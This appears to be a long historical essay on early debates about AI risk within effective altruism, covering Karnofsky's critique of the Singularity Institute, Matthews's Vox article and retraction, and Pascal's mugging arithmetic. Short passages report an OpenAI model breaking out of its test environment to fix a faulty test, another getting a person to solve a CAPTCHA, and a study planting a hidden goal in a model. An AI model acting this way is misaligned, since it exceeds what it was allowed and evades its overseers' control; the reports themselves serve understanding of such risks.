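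The AI systems that companies later built did not have goals written as formulas. Most safety research now studies trained neural networks and does not build on the theory the Singularity Institute was developing. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) wants to design systems whose safety people can analyse mathematically before using them. It contrasts this approach with other work in the field, including interpretability, safety training, and evaluations and safeguards for existing models.

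Karnofsky was therefore largely right that the Institute's theory would matter little to the first powerful AI systems. But he had expected people to work out how the human mind makes predictions and program a computer to do the same. Like the Institute, he imagined the builders would understand how their machine worked.

The theory could still become useful. RESI's founders, who include cryptographers, cite cryptography as a field that turned vague ideas into precise definitions and working protections. Wei Dai drew the opposite lesson from cryptography. RESI argues that testing can find failures but cannot rule out a whole class of them, which is a good reason to want proofs as well as experiments.

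Karnofsky's 90% figure has held up less well, because it applied to the whole distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. Another OpenAI model came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. These incidents are far less serious than human extinction, but they show why it matters whether an AI pursues its goals in ways its makers would accept.

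### The case against the organization

GiveWell usually recommended charities that repeated something already known to work. The Institute was attempting something new, so Karnofsky thought he had to judge the competence of its people. He considered its failure to answer his objections a bad sign, since explaining AI risk was one of its main jobs. He also expected claims this important to attract more impressive supporters if the Institute argued them well. People mentioned Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as supporters, but from watching them speak he suspected that both disagreed with the Institute's views. Muehlhauser said the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and the more impressive ones came later.

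Karnofsky also thought the Institute avoided ways of testing itself. In the 2011 interview, he had suggested that people with rare insight into AI should be able to earn patents or build commercial products, such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff said they lacked achievements partly because they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for instance, had started a programming language called Flare but dropped it after deciding that it addressed the wrong problem. Tallinn found the demand for products strange and compared it to insisting that a cure for a terminal disease should also be good for something else.

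The Institute's supporters often claimed to be unusually rational, but Karnofsky saw no good evidence that they were. He had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on rationality, but wrote that they did not prove their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball do not prove that their author can play. As evidence, he wanted to see successful companies, major awards or clear innovations. He feared that overconfidence led the Institute to blame its critics' reasoning when it should have re-examined its own. Muehlhauser answered that rationality is only a weak predictor of success. He still thought the staff were more rational than most people, though he admitted that they had often overestimated themselves and that he had too.

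Another complaint was that the Institute spent more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. Muehlhauser said it had needed to build a movement first, because a research team would require more money and exceptional mathematicians.

Karnofsky's most concrete complaint was about a 2009 theft that cost the Institute $118,803 out of a budget of $541,080, or about 22%. He had seen no satisfactory public account of what happened. Muehlhauser explained that two former employees had taken the money. The Institute had won court judgments against both and recovered several thousand dollars, and at least three staff members now checked its accounts regularly. Yudkowsky said the board had reported the theft knowing that doing so would hurt the Institute's reputation, partly because it owed its donors honesty.

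In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, the Institute's leaders were harder on themselves than Karnofsky had been. When Muehlhauser became director and called the Institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organization and had hoped to find someone who could. One reader wondered whether a group that had neglected basic books on managing a charity might also have neglected the basics in its disagreements with mainstream AI researchers. Another had seen the same mistakes at Wikimedia and other young charities, and considered the Institute normal.

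Karnofsky's criticisms of the organization were his best supported, since its director accepted many of them. The problems they identified were also the easiest to fix, because the Institute could replace its managers and hire a bookkeeper without resolving any dispute about AI. A donor who thought AI was dangerous could have agreed with all of these criticisms and still wanted someone to work on AI risk.

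### What Karnofsky advised donors to do

Karnofsky told donors who cared about existential risk not to settle for the Institute just because they knew of nobody else working on it. He still considered the cause promising. He suggested that donors use a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donations until the donor recommends a charity. This would show that money was available to a better organization and give the Institute a reason to improve. He again rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation.

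Muehlhauser argued that reforming the Institute would be easier than starting again, since it already had donors, supporters and experience. He also said that reform cost money, but some LessWrong readers doubted this, pointing out that several improvements had cost very little. Karnofsky later identified a deeper disagreement: Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky compared the Institute with the very few other groups working on AI risk, while he compared it with every charity that asked for donations.

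Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies, and said that better achievements or endorsements could also change his mind. Muehlhauser submitted three replies totaling 13,940 words. They did not persuade Karnofsky that the Institute was an outstanding place to give. He had also hoped that the Institute would accept his criticisms and improve, and it largely did, as Sinick acknowledged in 2014.

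### MIRI's change of course

After it became MIRI, the Institute concentrated on mathematical research for several years. By early 2024 it was prioritizing policy and public communication over that research. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares still thinks AI could cause human extinction within a decade and wants limits on developing advanced AI, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026).

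This brings MIRI closer to a position Karnofsky took in 2012. When people told him that rival teams would build agents in a race for power, he replied that such teams would probably ignore any theory of Friendliness, and that the right response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. MIRI now wants restrictions of this general kind, but it has not accepted tool AI as the safer alternative. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that engineers cannot make an AI into a docile tool by wishing for one, because training it to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

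## Critics in the press after EA Global 2015

Karnofsky and Wildeford had argued with advocates of prioritizing AI risk mostly on blogs and forums, where the two sides knew each other's work. The dispute reached the general press in August 2015, after the movement held its EA Global conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August. The journalist Dylan Matthews attended for the news site Vox and left worried.

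### What Matthews saw at Google

Matthews was sympathetic to the movement. He had written in the Washington Post about people who took highly paid jobs so that they could give more to global health charities, and he thought of effective altruists mainly as people who funded bed nets and campaigned for cage-free eggs. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalled being surprised by how much of the conference was about AI. The main panel, on AI takeover, featured Bostrom, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and MIRI's Nate Soares. Most of his conversations there were also about AI.

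Dylan Matthews's Vox article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, came out on 10 August 2015. He wrote that the movement had already saved lives, and he credited GiveWell with making philanthropy more attentive to evidence. But he thought a movement that had begun by fighting poverty was increasingly funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

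Dylan Matthews of Vox attributed the movement's focus on AI risk to its membership, which was mostly white, male and drawn heavily from the tech industry. In his view, computer scientists had persuaded one another that computer science was the best way to save the world, and people from such similar backgrounds were unlikely to notice flaws in the idea. He also feared that research meant to prevent a catastrophe could make one more likely, and he compared the argument for prioritizing AI risk to Pascal's mugging.

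Matthews also worried about groups that raise money and find recruits for the movement itself. He warned that too much of this would produce a movement "really good at expanding itself but not necessarily good at actually helping people." The blogger Matt Ball later reposted the passage in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021).

Matthews spent much less time on whether AI was dangerous. In *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, Ryan Carey found Matthews's doubts about AI safety work in a single paragraph. Matthews was unsure whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would let a machine dominate people, whether machines might remain tools, and how to define a friendly one. Carey replied that intelligence had given people their power over other animals, and that a powerful enough tool would let one person rule everyone else.

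Matthews had also written that people worried about AI assume the unborn count as much as the living. Carey answered that they can assume much less. If each of the next dozen generations is as large as the present one and matters a tenth as much, together they matter 1.2 times as much as everyone now alive.

One reader agreed with Carey that Matthews had no decisive argument against working on AI, but doubted that Matthews had meant to offer one, since most of the article was about the movement. Journalists at the 2015 conference had been free to report what they heard, but the organizers changed that rule for every later event because of Matthews's article.

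### Whether AI was taking over

Scott Alexander, who had not attended, thought Matthews had mistaken equal treatment of AI risk for dominance. In Slate Star Codex's *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), he cited a survey of 813 effective altruists, of whom 77 had given to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Respondents ranked global poverty first out of ten causes and AI risk fifth. Alexander believed even these figures exaggerated support for AI risk work, because websites concerned with AI had done the most to publicize the survey.

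He also counted about thirty events on the conference program, one explicitly about AI and two about existential risk more generally. Kaufman gave one of the other talks, which made the case for focusing on global poverty. He had expected to be on a panel, but found out about two hours beforehand that he was supposed to give a talk and skipped lunch to write it, according to his text of the talk, *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money towards education, development and renewable energy, spoke just before the AI panel.

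Alexander's count does not contradict Matthews's account of his conversations, because a program does not list what people discuss between talks. Alexander had heard that the AI panel got special billing, which he attributed mainly to Musk's fame.

He attributed the conversations to how little money AI received. He estimated that the world gave about $50 billion a year to fight global poverty and less than $5 million to reduce AI risk. Someone who told every donor they met to give to AI might therefore mean only that AI deserved more than one ten-thousandth of the total. This is a good defence of recommending AI to the next donor, but not of calling poverty a rounding error, which is a claim about how much poverty matters.

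Jiro, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, objected that "taking over" describes a process, so a cause can be taking over while its share is still small. Jiro argued that if a quarter of doctors came to believe in homeopathy, people would say it was taking over medicine. Alexander guessed that the share of effective altruists worried about AI was actually falling, because LessWrong readers had made up a large part of the movement in 2010, but he could not check this with only one year of survey data.

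Carl Shulman saw a modest shift the other way. Open Philanthropy had recently put $1 million into a program of AI safety grants that Musk was also funding, though it had given $25 million to GiveDirectly the week before. Jiro had the stronger argument, because one survey cannot show a trend and Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority by the following year.

Even if AI risk was gaining support, it might not have reduced donations to the poor. Kaufman thought advocates of AI risk were wrong, though not obviously so. He argued in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015) that most of them would have spent their donations on themselves if they had never heard of effective altruism. A few people had switched from Oxfam to MIRI, but he thought many more had joined the movement and greatly increased their giving to poverty charities.

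Kaufman gave no figures, but the survey puts a rough limit on how many donors the Against Malaria Foundation could have lost to MIRI. If none of MIRI's 77 donors gave to the foundation, and all of them would have done so had MIRI not existed, it lost 77 of a possible 288 donors, about 27%. The real loss was probably much smaller. But this counts only donors, and Matthews was also worried about the movement's attention and talent, which AI could take from poverty even if no donations moved.

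Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism published a reply called *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They wrote that those focused on AI were a minority, and that dismissing the suffering of people in poverty was indefensible. They also agreed with the criticism that the movement could be self-congratulatory and needed to become more diverse. One reader thought effective altruists made their disagreements look larger than they were by talking so much about the single best cause. Many who would never give their own money to an AI charity would still want some of the world's charitable money to go to AI safety.

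### Self-interest and narrow membership

Carey thought critics would call people who warned about AI risk uninformed if they were not computer scientists and self-serving if they were. Their backgrounds varied. Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI before he came to fear it, Bostrom had started out as a philosopher, and Russell was an established AI professor who became worried during a sabbatical.

Robert Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference, gave a fuller answer that December in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (Wiblin, 2015). He wrote that the first people to worry about AI were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers. He himself had been studying genetics and economics. Computer scientists, he wrote, had if anything been slower to become concerned than people in related fields.

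He added that the belief was not flattering, and that many people who accepted it became anxious and despondent because they saw no clear solution and did not think they were qualified to look for one. Almost everyone he knew who was especially worried about AI had first expected to do a great deal of good in another cause, such as poverty or factory farming.

Some of these objections only move Matthews's charge of self-flattery to a different group. One commenter thought he should have written "math and philosophy" instead of computer science, but MIRI's research consisted largely of mathematics, so a mathematician could find its conclusions as flattering as a programmer could. Another commenter recalled a better objection, which Kaufman had made soon after the article came out. Kaufman argued that computer scientists earned their money and prestige in companies, so it would have flattered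 them more to conclude that the best way to save the world was to get rich and donate.

Wiblin also argued that the charge could not count against AI risk even if it were true. If chefs and musicians were worried about AI and computer scientists were not, nobody would find that more convincing, although chefs have no stake in the matter. Someone who dismisses experts as biased and everyone else as ignorant cannot learn from anybody. He compared computer scientists to the physicists who he supposed had been the first to see the danger of nuclear weapons.

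He was right that bias is no evidence of safety, but it does make a warning less informative. Suppose computer scientists would become worried 80% of the time if AI were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were not. Their worry then multiplies the odds of danger by 4. If self-interest raises those figures to 90% and 60%, the multiplier falls to 1.5. A sceptic can discount self-interested experts for this reason, and chefs for a different one, and still listen to experts who stand to lose by speaking up. Russell was arguably one of them, since public fear of AI could hurt his own field.

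A commenter on Wiblin's post suggested a more charitable reading of Matthews, in which computer scientists might be right that AI is a problem but biased toward solving it with more computer science rather than lobbying or changing how society approaches the technology. Wiblin's argument does not address this version, because the people best able to recognize a danger are not always the best judges of what to do about it. The commenter thought there were good replies, including that some people already did other kinds of work and that technical research might matter more for AI than for mainly political problems.

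The movement's defenders admitted that its membership was narrow but had less to say about this criticism. Jennifer Rubenstein, a political theorist, described the membership similarly in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* (2016) and traced it to the movement's beginnings among young philosophers in Oxford and young entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley. But people from the same backgrounds had chosen bed nets a few years earlier, so the membership alone cannot explain why they turned to AI. To show that their narrow membership had blinded them, Matthews would have needed an objection to prioritizing AI risk that a more diverse group would have raised and this one had missed. Karnofsky and others had already been arguing for years over the doubts about AI in his article.

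### Whether the research would add to the danger

Matthews struggled to think of any response to AI risk except more AI research, which might bring the catastrophe closer. Carey replied that advocates were also talking to politicians, recruiting worried researchers and trying to forecast the technology. In their research, they aimed to make safety advance faster than raw capability. Russell, for example, had recently recommended more work on how machines can infer people's goals from their behaviour, and less on fine-tuning deep neural networks. Carey thought it would be very odd if all of these activities increased the danger.

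That fairly answers the claim that nothing useful could be done. But one activity that greatly speeds up AI could outweigh several that make it slightly safer, and Carey did not say how anyone would recognize such an activity in advance. Companies later did far more work on deep neural networks, the kind of research Russell had wanted less of.

### Srinivasan's review

In her review of MacAskill's book that September, Srinivasan extended the complaint about AI into an objection to the movement's method. She cited an Oxford student who had asked MacAskill whether to go into politics. He worked out that about one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become members of Parliament, estimated the resources a member controls, and valued her attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asked how he would do the same calculation for someone who wanted to become an anti-capitalist revolutionary.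 He would have to put a probability and a value on a world completely unlike our own. She argued that the less certain the numbers are, the less the calculation helps, until effective altruists are relying on common sense like everyone else.

Her greater worry was that people could use the method to tell themselves "exactly what we want to hear," and she gave AI as an example. She repeated Bostrom's calculation about 10^52 future lives, including its arithmetical error, and was not surprised that the conclusion appealed to Silicon Valley. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk had all funded research on existential risk, and she suggested that anyone would like to believe their work was overwhelmingly important for humanity.

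She made clear that her account of the conference came from Matthews, so the two articles are not independent evidence that AI dominated it. She also wrote that effective altruists wanted to put more money into AI research, but the people she had in mind wanted research on making AI safe. Much of Carey's reply depended on this distinction.

Srinivasan was right that guessed numbers are easy to adjust. In the earlier comparison between AI research and malaria nets, changing one guess reversed the result. But someone who would prefer to ignore AI can just as easily choose a low number. And many people who came to support the cause had not wanted to hear that it was important, including Karnofsky, who had argued against funding it for years.

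She also objected that the movement did not address the political causes of misery, such as debt, war, imperialism and international trade rules. She thought this comforted people who benefited from existing institutions. The objection applies to bed nets as much as to AI. She acknowledged that the movement's principles did not rule out supporting a revolution, and some members were already turning to immigration reform.

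This fits awkwardly with her complaint about uncertain numbers, since nobody can calculate the effect of a campaign against imperialism any better than the effect of research on AI. She would presumably answer that people can recognize an injustice without a calculation, since she wrote that nobody needs a sophisticated model to see that American prisons need fixing. But a donor who agrees still has to choose between prisons, debt and war, and she does not explain in her review how to do so.

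In *Beware Systemic Change* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Alexander gave a practical reason to stay out of politics. Bob, a character in an imagined dialogue, supposes that some effective altruists raise $10 million for the Democrats while others raise $10 million for the Republicans. These donations cancel out, whereas donations to fight malaria don't, because nobody raises money for the opposite cause. Bob's example depends on an even split, however. If effective altruists gave $15 million to one party and $5 million to the other, half of the $20 million would still have an effect, and they might largely agree on an issue such as immigration reform.

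### Academic critics and the problem of measurement

Scholars who criticized the movement in these years were mostly thinking of global health, and several of their objections were the opposite of Matthews's. They thought effective altruists cared too much about what they could measure, while he feared that the movement was abandoning measurable results for speculation.

The magazine Boston Review published a debate on effective altruism in July 2015, a month before the Vox article. Peter Singer opened it, and eleven people responded, according to HistPhil's *In The Boston Review* (2015). In *Response to 'The logic of effective altruism'* (2015), the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that nobody could measure precisely how much good a donated dollar does. He feared that trying to would draw money away from the political reforms that long-run economic growth may depend on.

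Singer accepted that randomized trials cannot test large reforms, but replied that effective altruists would support a reform if it had a higher expected value than their other options. So evidence that another strategy works better could not refute effective altruism, because its followers would adopt that strategy. Rubenstein rejected this kind of defence because she thought a movement that cares about consequences should be judged by what it regularly does, and its charity evaluators regularly favoured health programs and cash transfers because their effects were easier to measure.

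In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, Iason Gabriel described two biases that could affect which programs effective altruists support. Observational bias is the tendency to focus on areas where good evidence already exists. All but one of the charities that GiveWell and Giving What We Can then recommended treated neglected tropical diseases, a field with many randomized trials. Quantification bias is the tendency to ignore what the chosen measure leaves out. A program that spends all its money on condoms may prevent more suffering from HIV than one that also pays for treatment, but a count of healthy years omits the value of living in a society where sick people can hope for medicine.

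Work on AI risk was an obvious exception to both biases, since nobody could run a trial of it or count the years of healthy life it had saved. Gabriel mentioned existential risk only in passing, as a subject some effective altruists had taken up because they were willing to act on expected value. Rubenstein mentioned AI only briefly, listing the "robot apocalypse", a phrase she took from Srinivasan's title, among the movement's "more exotic causes".

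Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Effective altruism*, replied to Gabriel that he had described only part of the movement, which was much broader in its ethics, causes and methods. That is a good reply to someone who thinks effective altruists fund only what they can measure, but it would not have reassured Matthews, who objected to the direction in which the movement was broadening.

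### Matthews's retraction

In April 2026 Matthews wrote that he had been wrong. By then he had left journalism and was working for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He said he had not taken AI "remotely seriously enough", and that the people who had were therefore able to do extremely important work. He named three he had met in 2015. Chris Olah went on to help found Anthropic and the field that studies what happens inside neural networks. Amanda Askell now shapes the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Buck Shlegeris, then a programmer at PayPal, founded the AI safety group Redwood Research.

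The three are impressive but not a fair sample, because Matthews no longer remembered everyone he had talked to, and people whose bets failed are easier to forget.

He wrote that his mistake was dismissing the possibility that AI would improve quickly and transform society. He did not think he should have adopted anyone's exact view of how dangerous AI was or how it ranked against other causes. The people he had met disagreed about both questions then and still do, and Askell and Shlegeris were not yet working on AI safety full-time.

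He also tried to explain the error. In 2015 he had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists did, and insurers would be preparing for the shock. He now thinks these groups are worse at prediction than he had believed, or less interested in it. Most computer scientists had not foreseen how far deep learning would go.

Matthews had also distrusted anything that resembled futurism. He took self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outwit people seemed to require too many leaps of imagination. In the summer of 2015, neither OpenAI nor the transformer, the design behind today's language models, existed yet, so the case for powerful AI had to rely on abstract reasoning and extrapolation. Matthews still considers such reasoning risky, and cited the Extropians, an earlier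 group of futurists, as an example of it going badly wrong.

Matthews now puts much more trust in people who, before the end of 2015, already expected powerful AI, though he called this a blunt heuristic. As evidence he cited forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, which were very accurate except that they underestimated companies' revenue. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner had projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews expected the real figure to be $650 billion to $700 billion. These good results cover only one or two years of progress and spending, so they are weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe or whether anyone can prevent one.

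Matthews remains very sceptical of these forecasters' view that the economy will grow by 30% a year, though he no longer rules it out. He did not withdraw what he wrote about the movement's membership or about research that adds to the danger. He also did not say that donors in 2015 should have given to MIRI instead of buying bed nets.

One sceptical reader replied that being right about the progress of AI does not show that the safety work helped. The reader argued that films such as *The Terminator* had already made the danger familiar, and that companies had their own reasons to study how their models worked, because customers do not want a product nobody can understand. The reader could not name a breakthrough by MIRI or Redwood Research, and thought the movement might have done more good by sticking to malaria nets and cage-free campaigns, partly because its focus on AI had put people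 off.

Others answered that effective altruists had helped staff government AI safety institutes and independent testing groups, often for less pay than they could have earned elsewhere, and that starting this work earlier was valuable even if it would have happened anyway. Someone pointed to an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data could find the goal, but a team that could only question the model could not. The sceptic considered the experiment artificial. Another reader noted that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so concern about AI may end up funding many malaria nets.

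The charge that Matthews had not retracted also came up again. The blogger henryaj, who joined the movement in about 2013, argued in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that people who feared AI had helped to build it. Christiano and Amodei helped invent a way of training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also made the models useful enough to sell. Others in the movement worked out how predictably models improve with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. Amodei then pressed OpenAI to train one model on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, although many of his colleagues doubted it would work.

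henryaj conceded that all this might have happened without them. But it is close to what Matthews had feared in 2015, and to what Amodei had told Tallinn four years before that, when he warned that an attempt to defuse the bomb might set it off.

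## Did the case for AI risk rest on tiny probabilities?

Karnofsky in 2012 and Matthews in 2015 accused supporters of AI risk work of falling for Pascal's mugging by letting a tiny chance of a huge payoff determine their priorities. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky, who invented the thought experiment, rejected that kind of argument. They were right about Yudkowsky, but many other supporters did argue that way.

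### A puzzle, not a recommendation

In his 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3^^^^3 is unimaginably larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply 3^^^^3 by any probability that comes naturally to mind, the expected number of deaths outweighs everything else five dollars could do.

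Yudkowsky was worried about how to design an AI. One standard method gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability, halving it for every extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis in full. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe starts at about one in a million, and one that takes 332 bits starts at about one in 10^100. He explained in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that this penalty is enough to offset a mugger's offer to save 10^100 lives, since a magician from another universe would take more than 332 bits to describe. It isn't enough if the mugger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives. That number takes only a few more symbols to write, but the mugger's story would have to take about 10^100 bits to describe for its probability to be low enough.

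A machine that strictly followed the method would pay the mugger, although a person would not. Yudkowsky did not know what rule would make the machine refuse. He wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay the mugger himself, and he asked his readers for a solution.

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return many times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, because the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 10^18 happy days, so the expected return is 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 happy days in exchange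 for one. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal agreed that twice as many happy days are always twice as good and that he is not averse to risk. Bostrom shows where those assumptions lead and leaves readers to decide which one to give up.

### "Even a tiny chance"

Supporters of the Singularity Institute often told Karnofsky that the institute would be a good investment even if its arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one would like, because its goal was so important that a tiny probability of success was enough. He thought this issue was central to many of the differences between these supporters and donors to GiveWell's top charities.

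Matthews heard the same argument at Google three years later. In a passage that Ball reposted, he wrote that people commonly answered his doubts by saying that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk mattered more than global poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. Matthews objected that by this logic people should also pay a wizard who asks for $10 to cast a spell that prevents human extinction.

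The Institute's leading figures did not make this argument. Karnofsky acknowledged that Vassar and Yudkowsky had both rejected it. He later wrote that, among charities working on existential risk, his own statistical argument counted only against those that made no strong case for their impact and relied on the size of the stakes.

Yudkowsky was stricter about small probabilities than many of his critics. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he wrote that people who organize their lives around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge reward will almost certainly fail. In the comments he added that he was usually fine with ignoring a one-time probability of 0.1%, and that he would be uncomfortable building his life around one of 10%. He thought several new technologies were likely to affect humanity's survival, so anyone whose project had only a tiny chance of mattering should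 look for one with a better chance.

Yudkowsky also thought that sceptics made up numbers, and his example was a story people often tell to show why small risks matter. When the physicist Leo Szilard was trying to get Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously, Fermi said "Nuts!" and called them a remote possibility. Asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if you may die of it. Yudkowsky argued that nothing in the physics of the time made a chain reaction unlikely, so Fermi's mistake was to choose a number as low as ten per cent. He suspected that Fermi would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, if he had seen Rabi's reply coming.

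In 2013 a critic on LessWrong accused the Institute's supporters of relying on Pascal's wager, the older argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason to believe in God. Yudkowsky replied by posting the same sentence three times in capitals: *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. The critic was thinking of a recorded talk, and before watching it Yudkowsky promised to disown its argument if the talk gave safety research no better than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. The speaker had in fact multiplied four guesses:

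- an 80% chance that people eventually build advanced AI;
- an 80% chance that it kills everyone if it has no safeguards;
- a 40% chance that people manage to build safeguards;
- a 30% chance that current work is the reason they manage it.

Multiplying the guesses gives 7.7%. Yudkowsky thought some of them were too low, but said that sane people start internet companies on odds like 7%.

The critic answered that a donor instead needs to know the chance that humanity survives if the Institute gets the money and dies if it does not. The critic thought that chance should be very low for a group that had not shown it was impressive at anything else.

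Yudkowsky had already addressed part of this objection in his comment on the talk. He wrote that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar adds only a tiny amount to the probability of success. If $1 billion of research had a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe, $1,000 would buy a 1 in 10 million chance on average, and nobody would call the research a Pascal's mugging. He considered a project Pascalian only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of working. The distinction is sound, but it helps only donors who already believe that the whole effort has a reasonable chance, which the critic doubted.

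By the time he wrote *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky regretted having coined the term "Pascal's mugging." He complained in it that people had begun using the term for any charitable appeal with very high stakes, whether or not the probability was low.

### Counting the zeroes

Matthews also had no faith that anyone could tell how much a donation would reduce the risk from AI. He wrote that giving $1,000 to MIRI might reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.00000000000000001, or by a decimal with dozens more zeroes. With 10^52 future lives at stake, the donation would be brilliant if the first figure were right and worthless if the second were.

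Matthews's critics gave different values for his two numbers. Alexander counted them as 10^-17 and 10^-66, while Carey quoted them as roughly 10^-15 and 10^-50. Matthews multiplied each number by 10^52 and got 10^35 and 10^-13 lives, so he meant 10^-17 and 10^-65.

Matthews also misstated the reduction in risk in Bostrom's example, which was 10^-20. In the sentence that Philanthropy Daily (2015) quoted, he wrote it as 0.00000000000000001 percent, which is 10^-19. He then used the same decimal for the MIRI donation without the percent sign, which made it another 100 times larger. These slips illustrate how little feel people have for quantities of this size, but they do not affect his objection, since the two numbers he contrasted differ by a factor of 10^48.

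Alexander turned that into his reply. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, his Slate Star Codex post, he argued that nothing anyone seriously considers is as unlikely as 10^-66. He imagined a researcher about to switch on an unfriendly superintelligence when a tornado sucks him out of the laboratory. A meteorite hits him in mid-air, and terrorists blow up the building on which he lands. A newspaper blows over his body, reporting that the 2016 election between Trump and Sanders has ended in a perfect tie. It also lists the winning lottery numbers, which match the ticket in his pocket, and he had won the same lottery the week before. Alexander gave each event a rough probability, using the chance in any given second for the tornado, the meteorite and the bomb:

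10^-12 (tornado) × 10^-16 (meteorite) × 10^-15 (terrorists) × 10^-4 (Trump against Sanders) × 10^-2 (tie) × 10^-16 (two lottery wins) = 10^-65.

Alexander concluded that Matthews was treating this story as ten times more likely than a donation to MIRI preventing disaster. If the zeroes are counted correctly, Matthews was treating the two as equally likely, which is just as absurd.

Alexander accepted made-up numbers in principle, because a conclusion can hold for every plausible value. In one example from 80,000 Hours, a doctor adds about 4 years of healthy life per year by treating patients, but could add 300 by donating a tenth of a $150,000 salary. Even if the estimate for treating patients were fifty times too low, donating would still do more good. Alexander thought Bostrom's conclusion held up just as well. He also noted that scientists can estimate the yearly chance of a giant asteroid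 hitting the Earth, and that it is far higher than 10^-66. Someone who dismissed AI risk by assuming a probability that small would still have to explain why preventing asteroid impacts should not come before helping the poor.

Carey thought Matthews had confused uncertainty with scepticism. Carey argued that someone who is unsure about Matthews's four questions, such as whether human-level AI is possible, should put the probabilities nearer 50% than 10^-50. Four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, would still have about a 6% chance of all being true.

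Carey also quoted a comparison from Wiblin, who had estimated that one volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result. Wiblin had never heard anyone reject volunteering merely because it offered a small chance of a large payoff, though people may doubt that it is worth the effort.

### How likely success had to be

Alexander showed that one of Matthews's numbers was far too low, but this does not establish how high the true number is. At GiveWell's 2013 estimate of $3,400 per life saved, $1,000 spent on malaria nets saves about 0.29 lives. To do as much good, a $1,000 donation to AI research would have to reduce the risk of extinction by the amounts in the table, which depend on how many lives are at stake.

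| Lives at stake | Reduction in risk that $1,000 must buy |
|---|---|
| 10^52 (Bostrom's figure with minds on computers) | 3 × 10^-53 |
| 10^16 (his more cautious figure) | 3 × 10^-17 |
| 7 billion (people alive in 2013) | 4 × 10^-11 |

Alexander's reply works well for a donor who accepts the top row, because any believable probability is far above 10^-53, but it is not enough for the other rows. With 10^16 future lives, even Matthews's larger number, 10^-17, is about a third of the reduction needed. For a donor who counts only people alive now, it is about four million times too small. That donor would find a reduction of 10^-10 per $1,000 attractive, but ridiculing 10^-65 does not establish that a donation can achieve that.

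Matthews could have made his point with ordinary numbers. Suppose two donors, who both count only people alive now, are considering a $1 billion research program. Each estimates the chance that AI would otherwise cause extinction, the chance that research could prevent this, and the chance that this program would be the research that does. The first donor puts each chance at 10%, which gives the program a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone, at about $140 per life saved. The second puts each at 1%, which gives it a one in a million chance, at about $140,000 per life. The first donor should therefore fund the program, and the second should buy bed nets.

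Yudkowsky, by contrast, usually ignored a one-time chance of 0.1%. At those odds he would presumably have turned down the program for both donors, even though the first donor's estimate makes it far cheaper per life than nets. He could follow this rule and still support work on AI risk because he thought the real chance was much higher.

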